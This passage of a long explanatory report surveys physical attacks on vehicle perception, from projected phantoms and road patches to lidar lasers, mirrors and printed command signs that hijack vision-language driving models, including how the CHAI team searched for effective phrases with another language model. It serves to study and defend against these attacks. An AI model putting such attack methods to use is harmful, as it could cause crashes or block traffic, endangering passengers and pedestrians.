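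Tesla first declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration, switching on an experimental stop-sign feature that ordinary owners couldn't use. This was a good objection to the stop-sign demonstration, which the researchers left out of their first paper. They replied that the change had no influence on the car's sudden braking for a projected person or its steering towards the oncoming lane, so Tesla's objection doesn't address these more dangerous results.

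After the billboard experiments, Tesla made a different argument, writing to the team that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver" with their hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that people don't give the road their full attention while using Autopilot, and that manufacturers should reduce the threat regardless of their warnings.

### Would the same input fool a person?

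Mobileye has used two different criteria for what counts as an attack. Its executives told Ars Technica that they count an input as spoofing only if a person would not be expected to recognise it as an attack. By that criterion, a street sign projected onto a building doesn't count, because a driver can tell that it isn't real. But when McAfee put tape on a road sign, the company said it wasn't an attack because a person would misread the sign too.

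If both limits apply, a change counts only when people overlook it and still read the sign correctly. Infrared light on a stop sign would qualify, but most attacks in the research literature would not. A narrow definition may help in deciding which reports deserve a reward, but it does not reduce the chance that a car will act on a false sign.

Mobileye's claim that people could also misread the taped sign is plausible but untested. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realise it had been altered, but that doesn't establish whether they read 35 or 85. Most of the projected phantoms would not have fooled a typical human driver, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, another Ars Technica article, so there the comparison with people weakens the company's argument.

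### Is the problem confined to old hardware?

Pointing to the camera's age was a reasonable response to the tape attack, since McAfee's one test of a newer model found no error. But Povolny told MIT Technology Review that Teslas with the old camera could not be upgraded to newer hardware. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation, so the weakness would last as long as those cars did.

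Newer hardware didn't stop phantom attacks. The Ben-Gurion team fooled one generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer with a projector and the next with a billboard. Reflective patches and false signs have also fooled more recent cars. A manufacturer can show that a new camera resists a known alteration, but this is little evidence that it will resist alterations nobody has tried on it.

### Can other data correct the camera?

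The additional data Mobileye promised would help most against the tape. If a map records a limit of 35 mph, the car can treat a sign reading of 85 as a probable error. A map helps less at roadworks, where temporary limits are supposed to differ from it, and it can't show whether a pedestrian is in the road.

A second sensor helps only if the software relies on its readings. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but it still braked for a flat image, which has no depth for those sensors to measure. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car reacted even if only the camera detected something.

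That policy has a sound reason, since a car that ignored every object detected by only one sensor would sometimes ignore a real person. Ben Nassi told WIRED that such a system would "probably have some accidents". Cross-checking sensors reduces false braking but increases the risk of missing real obstacles, and an engineer who worries more about missed obstacles leaves the car vulnerable to phantoms. Driverless cars carry more sensors and can strike a different balance.

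The researchers also tried to solve the problem with the camera alone. Their system, GhostBusters, combines four small neural networks that check whether an object's light, surroundings, surface and depth look real. In the team's own tests, it had a true positive rate of 99.4% and no false positives. If it performed nearly as well in traffic, carmakers could use it to reject many phantoms without adding a sensor. However, an attacker who knew about the system could design images to pass it, and the team tested it against some attacks of this kind.

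### Does the driver have time to take over?

In Tesla's view, telling drivers to supervise the car settles who is responsible for a crash. Supervision prevents a crash only if the driver can notice the error and correct it in time. Of the three demonstrations, only McAfee's shows a driver doing so, and that driver knew what was about to happen.

Sato, Shen and colleagues designed their attack with the supervising driver in mind. It targets lane centring in openpilot, which detects the lane lines, plots a path midway between them and steers along it. The attack is a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. Its pattern makes the detected lines bend, so the plotted path bends too. The team left the real lane lines visible so that a driver would see an ordinary lane.

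The car limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph one misread camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to keep working over many frames, even though every small turn of the wheel changes the camera's view of the patch. The researchers simulated the car's movement while computing the pattern, so that each new frame reflected the earlier steering errors.

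They digitally added the patches to 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to push the car once to the left and once to the right in each. The attack counted as a success if the car crossed the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average reaction time to a road hazard according to a California handbook for commercial drivers. The least noticeable version succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, taking 0.90 seconds on average. Two versions that were easier to see worked every time.

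In the follow-up study *WIP* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues divide the 2.5-second reaction time into 1.75 seconds to perceive the hazard and 0.75 seconds to move. Even a driver on high alert needs the 0.75 seconds to move. If the car leaves the lane one second after it starts to drift, the driver has 0.25 seconds to notice the drift and decide to act.

A car that leaves its lane has not yet hit anything, however, and how long the driver has to respond depends on what the car does wrong. The table gives rough figures for drivers who react after 1 second and after 2.5 seconds. It assumes that a car that misreads a speed limit accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and that one reacting to a phantom brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The last row uses the highway figure from the road-patch study, in which a car centred in its lane starts to cross the line after drifting 0.735 metres.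 It assumes that the car drifts that far in 0.9 seconds with constant sideways acceleration, so the distance grows with the square of time.

| Error | After 1.0 second | After 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car accelerates towards a misread limit | 4 mph faster | 11 mph faster |
| Car brakes from 30 mph for a phantom | Slowed to 17 mph | Stopped |
| Car steers out of its lane | 0.9 m off course, just over the line | 5.7 m off course, more than a full lane |

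Tesla's argument is strongest when the car misreads a speed limit. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond is going too fast, but can usually still slow down safely.

A supervising driver is a much weaker safeguard against false braking. In its answer to Keen, Tesla mentioned the steering wheel and the brakes, but neither helps when the car is braking for no reason. The driver would have to make sure the road was clear and then press the accelerator. By then the car may have stopped, and whether anyone gets hurt depends mainly on the driver behind.

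When the steering error is fast, a car that has only touched the line after one second will have entered the next lane after 2.5 seconds. The 5.7-metre figure is probably too high for a single patch, because it applies only if the pattern misleads the car the whole time. At 65 mph, a car crosses a 36-metre patch in about 1.2 seconds and may then detect the real lines again.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* measured accidents instead of lane departures. In its simulations, with driver intervention as the only safeguard, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents that false steering would have caused, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. When the attack distorted the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, drivers prevented between 40% and 55%, depending on their reaction time. These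 percentages didn't fall steadily as reactions slowed, so small differences between them mean little. But the results suggest that an attentive driver reduces the danger without removing it, even with unusually quick reactions.

### How far the road-patch results apply to real cars

The team never drove a car over a printed patch because they had no private test site and openpilot would not engage below 28 mph on their car. Instead, they tested the steps of the attack separately.

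To check that a printed patch would work, the team built a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed openpilot's camera at them. Under 12 levels of light, the system tried to steer more than 20 degrees to the left, close to what the team had designed the patch to cause. The brightest level was 1,210 lux, comparable to noon on an overcast day, so the test did not cover direct sun.

The researchers drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot along a dead-end road, past cardboard boxes just outside the lane, and fed false lane detections directly into the software. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false detections and in none of the ten without them. The Camry's collision warning sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. The boxes may have been a hard test for the brakes, because carmakers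 design automatic braking mainly to detect vehicles and people. The runs didn't test whether a driver could have intervened.

An attacker would need full knowledge of the software, which is public for openpilot but not for most other systems. They would also need a lot of printed material, since the patches in the main experiments were 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long. A version made of eight pieces still succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, but the pieces would cover more than 100 square metres of road. The team estimated from videos of ordinary road repairs that two people could lay each piece in 5 to 10 seconds. That seems optimistic for a sheet over seven metres long that has to lie in exactly the right place.

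The studies are therefore good evidence that a lane-centring system can fail faster than its driver can react, but weaker evidence that someone could use a printed pattern to cause such a failure in an unfamiliar production car.

### Are drivers watching?

The reaction times above assume that the driver is looking at the road. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated crashes of Teslas on Autopilot and had enough data on 109 of them to work out when an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. It found that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. That would normally have given an attentive driver time to brake or steer.

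The regulator concluded that Autopilot had a "weak driver engagement system" that didn't suit the wide range of conditions in which Autopilot would operate, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". This is direct evidence for Mirsky's reply to Tesla. But crashes are a biased sample because attentive drivers avoid most of them, so we can't use the 59 cases to estimate what share of Autopilot users are distracted at any moment. The findings also concern cars before a 2023 recall that changed the warnings to drivers.

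A physical adversarial attack is harder for a driver to catch in time than the hazards in those crashes. A careful driver can see a stationary lorry from a distance and take over early, but if a patch looks like a road repair, the driver can't see the danger until the car starts to turn.

In an online survey, Sato and colleagues asked 100 drivers to imagine that lane centring was steering their car. They showed the drivers pictures of the road as the car approached a patch and asked at each point whether they would take over. For the two less visible versions of the patch, fewer than 15% said they would take over when the car was 2.5 seconds from leaving the lane, about the same as for a plain patch with no pattern. For the most visible version, fewer than 25% said they would take over at any point before the steering went wrong.

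The researchers accepted only people who were happy to let the system drive on the unaltered road, so the sample was more trusting than drivers in general. They also didn't show anyone the eight-piece version, which looks less like a normal repair. But people who study a picture of the road surface are likely to notice more than drivers in traffic.

### What the industry did about the road patches

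In August 2020, the team began contacting 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems. According to the project's website, *Dirty Road Can Attack*, ten replied that they had started to investigate, and some met the researchers. These companies responded more openly than Tesla and Mobileye did to the earlier demonstrations, but this is the researchers' account of private correspondence. On the website, the researchers don't name the companies or report that any changed a product.

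Manufacturers had no simple fix to adopt. Sato and colleagues tried five standard ways of cleaning up the camera image before it reaches the neural network, such as compressing or blurring it. Each weakened the attack only at settings that also made the car leave its lane on normal roads. At settings that didn't disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

A detailed map of the lanes could expose a false bend. At the time of the study, driver-assistance systems generally didn't use such maps, and Tesla had rejected them as impossible to scale up. Relying on maps could also cause false alarms, because an ordinary car doesn't know its position precisely enough to tell a small mapping error from an attack.

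The researchers also proposed warning drivers when the road surface ahead could mislead the car. To be useful, the warning would have to come at least 2.5 seconds before the steering went wrong. Stricter monitoring of the driver's attention is easier to introduce. It should reduce the harm from misread speed limits and other errors that develop slowly, but it can't make up for a steering error that takes the car out of its lane in under a second.

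## How exposed are cars with no driver?

In a driverless car, only the car itself or its operator can catch a perception error. Waymo, the largest driverless service in the United States, opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, which brought it to 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg put them at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, figures Herger repeats in the German version of his post, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.

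Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, and use detailed maps that the company makes in advance. Remote staff can advise a car when its software requests help, but the software does the driving. Tesla, which launched a robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, relies on cameras to see the road, without lidar or radar. A camera-only car can still use a map, traffic rules and advice from remote staff, but it has no other type of sensor to check its cameras against.

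### What could catch a camera's mistake?

A robotaxi with a stored map can stop at a sign that stickers hide from its cameras, and it can treat an unmapped sign as suspect. But if it ignored every unmapped stop sign, it would drive past a real one that a road crew had just put up. Designers therefore have to let the cameras overrule the map in some situations, which an attacker could try to imitate.

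The car also has to know where it is on the map. Many self-driving systems locate the car partly by matching lidar scans to stored ones, and researchers have disrupted this matching by firing lasers at the lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes a vehicle on a fixed route, such as an autonomous bus, that finds its position by lidar alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors, where earlier methods had often failed because of the many landmarks. They also found a defence, which is to compare the lidar's estimate with the vehicle's motion sensors. A robotaxi that combines lidar with motion sensors and GPS would be harder to attack than a bus that relies on lidar alone.

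A second type of sensor helps most against false objects, such as a person projected onto the road. It helps much less against an altered sign, because the sign is a real object of the right shape. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) points out that radar and lidar may be unable to read signs or detect the state of traffic lights or lane markings, so the car still depends on its cameras for these.

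As another safeguard, a car that misses a stop sign can still brake for a vehicle it detects on the crossing road. But a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. If a parked lorry blocks the view of the side road until the car is 5 metres from the junction, the car will detect the other vehicle too late. This safeguard also doesn't help when a car misreads a speed limit.

Remote staff can help when a car detects a problem, for instance when it has stopped for an obstacle and can't find a way round. A person looking at the camera images could see that the supposed obstacle was only a poster. But a car that misreads a sign with high confidence is unlikely to request help, and remote staff can't assess the scene in time to prevent a crash two seconds away.

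### When two sensors disagree

If only one of the two sensors, lidar or camera, detects an obstacle, the software has to decide which sensor to rely on. If an attack has a 10% chance of fooling the camera and, independently, a 10% chance of fooling the lidar, its chance of success depends on the software's rule for when to brake.

| Rule | Hiding a real obstacle | Creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
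| Camera only | 10% | 10% |
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 1% | 19% |
| Brake only if both do | 19% | 1% |

With either rule, adding lidar makes one kind of attack ten times less likely to succeed and the other almost twice as likely. Real software is subtler because it can weigh the confidence of each sensor's detection and the object's apparent distance. The "better safe than sorry" policy that the Ben-Gurion team attributed to Tesla amounts to braking if either sensor detects something.

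How much weight a car gives each sensor affects whether an attack influences its braking at all. Zhang and colleagues traced how lidar attacks could lead to a collision, and several of the routes they found required the lidar to dominate the combined sensor result.

Few researchers have attacked a car's sensors in combination. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that most targeted a single type of sensor. They argue that the step that reconciles data from the sensors can become a point of failure. They tested their own example, an infrared laser combined with false lidar signals, only in a digital simulation.

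Gupta and Passerone describe an older example, the frustum attack. A single camera shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly. The attacker adds false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance, so the two sensors appear to agree. Its designers tested the attack on five models that combine camera and lidar and three that use lidar alone.

### An object that fools both sensors

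The 1% in the table assumes that the sensors fail independently. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a single change that would make both fail. They altered an object's shape, because this changes both the camera image and the lidar measurements. Their method starts with a digital model of an object such as a traffic cone and adjusts its surface until neither detector reports it. The finished cone looks worn or broken. This is a white-box attack, although the team reports that its objects also worked on other fusion systems.

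*Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation by one team member, Wang (2024), reports the tests. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software crashed in all 100 runs with the altered cone and in none with an ordinary one. In the physical tests, the team 3D-printed a full-size altered cube and scanned it with a lidar on a real car, but tested camera and lidar together only on a model road at about one-seventh scale.

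This is the strongest evidence that two sensors can fail together, but it doesn't show that a full-size object would fool a moving car. Hitting a hollow plastic cone would do little damage. A Waymo's radar might not help here, because plastic reflects radio waves weakly.

### Lasers aimed at the lidar

A laser fired at a lidar disturbs the sensor directly, so it isn't a physical adversarial attack, but it is relevant to how reliably a car's lidar can correct errors from its cameras.

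*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, describes a roadside device built by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. The device finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and floods it with laser pulses, which makes real objects disappear from the lidar data. On a private road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards the device, which began its attack from about 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the device.

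At 60 km/h, the laser attack hid the pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over the same distances, so the laser caused most of the misses.

The evidence is weaker for a newer lidar that marks its pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. The team developed a second attack to get past this feature. When the car was 50 to 70 metres from the pedestrian, the attack succeeded every time at 60 km/h, and the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack. At 20 to 30 metres, the reported success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The laser may therefore have made no difference at the distance that matters most for braking.

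The researchers also attacked a development vehicle with one older lidar while it drove itself using Autoware. At 5 km/h it drove into an inflatable car that it would normally have stopped for, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. Sato and colleagues conclude that combining sensors is "far from being sufficient as a defense". Their experiment doesn't support this well, because the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar and they didn't test whether a camera would have caught the error.

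The device is expensive, and the flood of pulses leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data. Sato and colleagues think a car could detect this pattern and slow down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover the missing objects. The real echoes still reach the lidar, which normally discards them because the attacker's pulses are stronger. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so several receivers record the same false pulses at once, while real echoes differ from one receiver to the next. A neural network that uses these differences restored 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving.

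### Mirrors

Setting up mirrors alters the road environment and can mislead a lidar without any electronics. A lidar calculates an object's position as if each pulse travelled in a straight line, so if a pulse bounces off a mirror and hits something else, the lidar places that object behind the mirror. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) set up about US$60 worth of mirror tiles at a junction and sent a Kia Soul running Autoware towards them at 8 km/h. The car stopped for an object that didn't exist at each of the three mirror angles they tried. With the largest set of mirrors, its detector classified the object as a vehicle with 74% confidence.

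The team also made a traffic cone disappear from the lidar data by placing a mirror between the cone and a parked car. The mirror was itself an obstacle in front of the car, which makes the result less alarming.

The car's object detector used only lidar. The false vehicle would not have appeared in a camera image, so Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing the two sensors as a defence. But if the car brakes whenever either sensor detects something, it would still stop. In a simulation, a car behind the target then ran into it, but that car followed simple rules, so the result is weak evidence of how often a human driver would crash.

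### Stripes and flashes that mislead cameras

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with a pair of cameras instead of a lidar. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the cameras and *d* is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of half a metre, an object 25 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and measure a shift of 25 pixels. It then places the object 20 metres away.

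Researchers used this weakness to make part of a vehicle seem closer than it was by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto its back. The error was large enough to trigger braking, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The university gives no distance, speed or success rate, so it is hard to judge how practical the attack is. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. Ordinary fences can trigger it too, so manufacturers have a safety reason to fix it even if nobody ever attacks a car this way.

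An attacker can also try to hide an object from paired cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a printed covering that makes an object appear to be about as far away as its background. In both cases, a lidar would provide a separate measurement of distance, which a camera-only car lacks.

Domeke and colleagues attacked the way cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas. Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession with different exposure times and merge them. A rapidly flashing light can affect some of these pictures more than others, so the merged image may come out too dark, too bright or streaked. The attacker doesn't need to know how the camera merges the pictures or to match its timing exactly.

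Researchers placed a 2-watt light 3 metres in front of a parked car fitted with a device running openpilot. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. Openpilot's display stopped showing a planned path or a warning that the path was blocked, but the researchers couldn't tell which part of the software was responsible.

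The effect was weak in daylight. In simulations with a stronger light, it fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in less than a second. A camera that didn't merge exposures also produced many darkened frames, so the bright flashes may cause some of the effect by themselves. Lidar and radar would be unaffected.

| Attack | Equipment | Distance and speed | Result | Did a self-driving car move during the test? |
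|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped object (Cao and colleagues) | 3D-printed object | Both sensors tested only at model scale | Crashes in 100 of 100 simulated runs | Only in simulation |
| Laser aimed at lidar (Sato and colleagues) | Infrared camera, motor, lasers | Up to 110 m; 60 km/h with a human driver | At least 96% success down to 20 m, on one lidar | Yes, a research vehicle at 5 and 15 km/h |
| Mirrors (Yahia and colleagues) | Mirror tiles, about US$60 | From about 20 m, 8 km/h | Stopped at all three mirror angles | Yes, a research car |
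| Repeating pattern (University of Florida) | Projector | Not stated | Distance error large enough to trigger braking | Not stated |
| Flashing light (Domeke and colleagues) | 2-watt light | 3 m, parked | Cone area badly darkened in 23% of frames | No |

None of these tests involved a robotaxi in service. In the two that stopped or crashed a real self-driving vehicle, the vehicle ran open-source software and travelled at no more than 15 km/h. Neither tested whether a camera would have corrected the lidar's error.

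### What if every car makes the same mistake?

A poster at one junction that fools one robotaxi may fool every similar car that passes, but it wouldn't affect the rest of the fleet. An attacker who wanted to disrupt a city would have to put up many posters.

An attacker with a laser can typically spoof the lidar of only one vehicle at a time, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. They propose that cars share their scans, so that they can detect a false object in one scan by comparing it with the others. Sharing data would work badly against a printed sign, because neighbouring cars with the same software could all misread it and appear to confirm the error.

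False stops could cause serious disruption without a crash. Suppose 10 robotaxis an hour use a lane and a false obstacle stops each of them for two minutes until remote staff send it on. They would block the lane for 20 minutes of every hour, and 30 cars an hour could block it almost continuously. Passengers would be stuck, and an ambulance might not get through. If posters appeared in several places, remote staff would have more cars to help at once, so each stop could last longer.

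Robotaxis have already blocked traffic without being attacked, so obstruction is a more plausible goal than a crash for someone who wants to embarrass an operator. Putting a traffic cone on the bonnet would still be an easier way to stop a car than computing an adversarial pattern.

An attack on a shared fleet is also easier to notice. If a poster stops five privately owned cars in a day, each owner may dismiss it as a glitch, but a fleet operator can see five unexplained stops in the same place. An operator could also compare what the cameras detect with the map. If successive cars fail to detect a stop sign that is on the map, the sign is probably missing, covered or altered, and the company can send someone to check it even if every car stopped correctly.

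The operator can then route its cars around the junction while it investigates, which is much quicker than retraining a model. Once engineers have a fix, they can install it fleet-wide. A single pattern is therefore likely to work against robotaxis only briefly, provided its effects are visible. But rerouting may also give an attacker part of what they want, since a few posters could close a street to the service.

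These advantages help least with errors that are rare but dangerous. If a pattern makes one car in a thousand misjudge a junction, a collision might be the first clear sign of the problem.

### What outsiders can't test

Researchers can borrow or rent a production car to test it, but not a robotaxi. Anyone can order a ride, but a passenger can't take the car to a closed track or inspect its data, and testing altered signs on a public road could endanger other people.

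Outsiders therefore don't know how much weight a robotaxi's software gives to each sensor, when a camera can overrule the map, or how many cars each remote worker looks after. They also don't know whether the operator would notice five odd stops at one junction. An attack's success could depend on any of these. The results from Autoware and Apollo don't resolve these unknowns, because a commercial operator may have added checks that the open-source versions lack.

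Before publishing, Sato and colleagues reported their laser attack to companies that use lidar in level 3 and level 4 cars. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Operators could let independent researchers test the cars on a closed track with altered signs, mirrors and lasers, and publish how the cars responded. This would show whether the cars have such countermeasures without revealing the operators' software.

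## Are cars steered by end-to-end or vision-language models easier to mislead?

Most of the attacks so far exploit a component with one job, such as detecting signs or lane lines. Some newer driving systems have no such separate components. *Beyond Crash* explains that an end-to-end model is a single neural network that takes in camera images, the car's speed and the next point on its route, and outputs a path for the controller to follow. The path is usually a row of points on the road ahead.

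An attacker who targets a sign detector has to make it detect signs incorrectly. In an end-to-end model, anything in the camera image can influence the car's path, including an advertisement that a sign detector would ignore. This gives an attacker more places to put a pattern. It also makes errors harder to trace, because the car may swerve without recording a false sign.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can read the words in a scene. In DriveLM, a research system, such a model answers a series of questions about the camera images, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and then one about what the car should do. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, directly outputs the path or driving commands. Developers hope these models will cope with rare situations, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign.

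A vision-language model's ability to read also makes a new kind of attack possible. A conventional sign detector has no class for a sheet of paper with PROCEED written on it, so the sheet has no effect. A vision-language model converts the camera image and its developer's written instructions into the same kind of internal representation, and its language component produces an answer from both. Nothing in this process reliably separates the developer's words from the words on the sheet. Chatbots have the same weakness when they process web pages containing hidden commands, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

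### Signs that give orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether written signs could control a car's decisions. They asked DriveLM's questions of two general-purpose models: GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They digitally added the signs to real street photographs of scenes where a wrong action could cause a collision. An attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted, such as driving on while pedestrians were crossing.

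To find the wording, the team had another language model propose short commands, tested each one on the target, and fed back the results so that the model could improve its proposals. A search program then varied the phrase and the colours and kept the combination that worked in the most photographs.

The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but must know its system prompt (its developer's standing instructions) and be able to send it many images. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents or leaks often reveal these instructions. They are less likely to be revealed for a car, and an attacker would probably have to develop the sign on a public model and hope that it also worked on the car's model. The study tested the signs on new images, but didn't report whether a sign developed on one model worked on the other.

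The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's action.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

News reports cite an 81.8% success rate, which the team measured on the photographs it used to design the signs for GPT-4o. The rate on new photographs was practically the same, so the signs didn't depend on details of particular scenes.

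InternVL was harder to mislead, but it also drove much worse. Even with no sign, it chose the attacker's action in a third of the new photographs. The signs added only 18 percentage points, and the paper's ranges for the rates with and without signs overlap. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it recognises text better.

The signs' wording mattered more than their appearance. In a test of signs telling the car to proceed, phrases from the search worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time in plain colours such as black and white, and 84% after the team also optimised the colours. Someone who copied a good phrase could therefore skip optimising the colours. Guessing a phrase is less reliable. Two obvious commands shown in the paper failed, though one worked after the team changed only the sign's colours. The researchers don't yet know why appearance can make this difference,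 according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and passers-by might find these harder to recognise as commands. In one scene with a real stop sign, GPT-4o's recommendation changed from stopping to turning left when the team added its own sign.

For the physical test, the researchers put a second robot in front of a small robot car in a university building and placed printed signs on or near the obstacle. The success rates are based on the model's answers to photographs from the car's camera, not on collisions. For the comparison photographs, the team removed the objects that carried the signs, so the test doesn't show what effect a blank sheet would have had. One of GPT-4o's answers mentioned that the car might hit something but still recommended driving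 on because the sign suggested it was safe.

The CHAI team didn't test a production car, and it used general-purpose models with no special training for driving. Such models are still poor drivers. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers connected leading language models to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive it around cones in a car park. The car moved in short lurches. The CHAI results are good evidence that written words can outweigh a visible hazard in a model of this type, but weak evidence about any particular car.

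### Patterns on billboards and bus shelters

Patterns with no readable words can mislead vision-language models too. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three publicly available driving models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in a simulator. In one scenario, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, with a one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter. In the other, a car passed a billboard at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right.

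The patches were meant to make the models recommend accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning into the barrier. Across both scenarios, the models did so in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, taken half a second apart, so requiring a few frames in a row to agree would not have filtered them out.

With the patch, the models' descriptions of the scene often left out the pedestrian. Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it. LeapVAD's included the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the patch, but it recommended accelerating in 68%. Because these add up to 116%, it must have done both in at least 16% of frames.

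In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same group tested whether a patch designed on one model works on the others. These are the success rates at the crossing:

| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
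| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The patches lost little of their effect when used on a different model. The paper reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, meaning a patch's success rate on the new model divided by its success rate on the original one. By that definition, the LeapVAD patch has a transfer rate of 101% on OmniDrive, not the 85% in the paper. The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the models' vulnerability to the vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers for the language component. If several carmakers built on similar public encoders, one patch might affect all their cars. Combining several models' answers helped only a little, and attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

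Both studies describe the attack as black-box, but it requires extensive access to the model. The team counted about 6,000 queries to design one patch. The team also tested each candidate patch in five slightly different views, which would bring the total to 30,000 if each view required its own query. An attacker could not make that many queries by watching cars pass a billboard, so they would again have to rely on transfer from a public model.

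Whether an attack transfers between research models has been a poor guide to whether it works on production cars, as Wang and colleagues found with hiding attacks. The newer studies compare the patches only with scenes that have no patch, not with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern. They also count unsafe recommendations but don't report how often the simulated car hit anything.

The patches were also surprisingly effective for their size. Ten metres before the crossing, the patch took up 5% to 7% of the picture's width, or less than 1% of its area if the patch looked roughly square. Burbano and colleagues tried a patch designed with full knowledge of a different model. It covered 5.5% of the picture's area but changed a drone's choice of landing site only 10% of the time. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is a good reason for another team to repeat the work. Fernandez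 and colleagues say that physical displays still need to be tested on a closed course.

### A screen on the vehicle ahead

A billboard can influence a passing car for only a few seconds. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker's vehicle instead stays about 12 metres ahead of the victim's car and uses a screen on its back to draw the car to a different destination. The attacker prepares a small set of patterns, each meant to steer the car by a different amount, and switches between them on the way. The screen turns off at red lights so that the car stops normally.

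In simulation, the attack brought the car to within 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The two driving programs tested, SimLingo (a vision-language-action model) and TCP (an end-to-end network that doesn't process language), gave the same result, so in this study a language component made the car neither easier nor harder to hijack. The attack succeeded less often on longer routes. Across both programs, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three.

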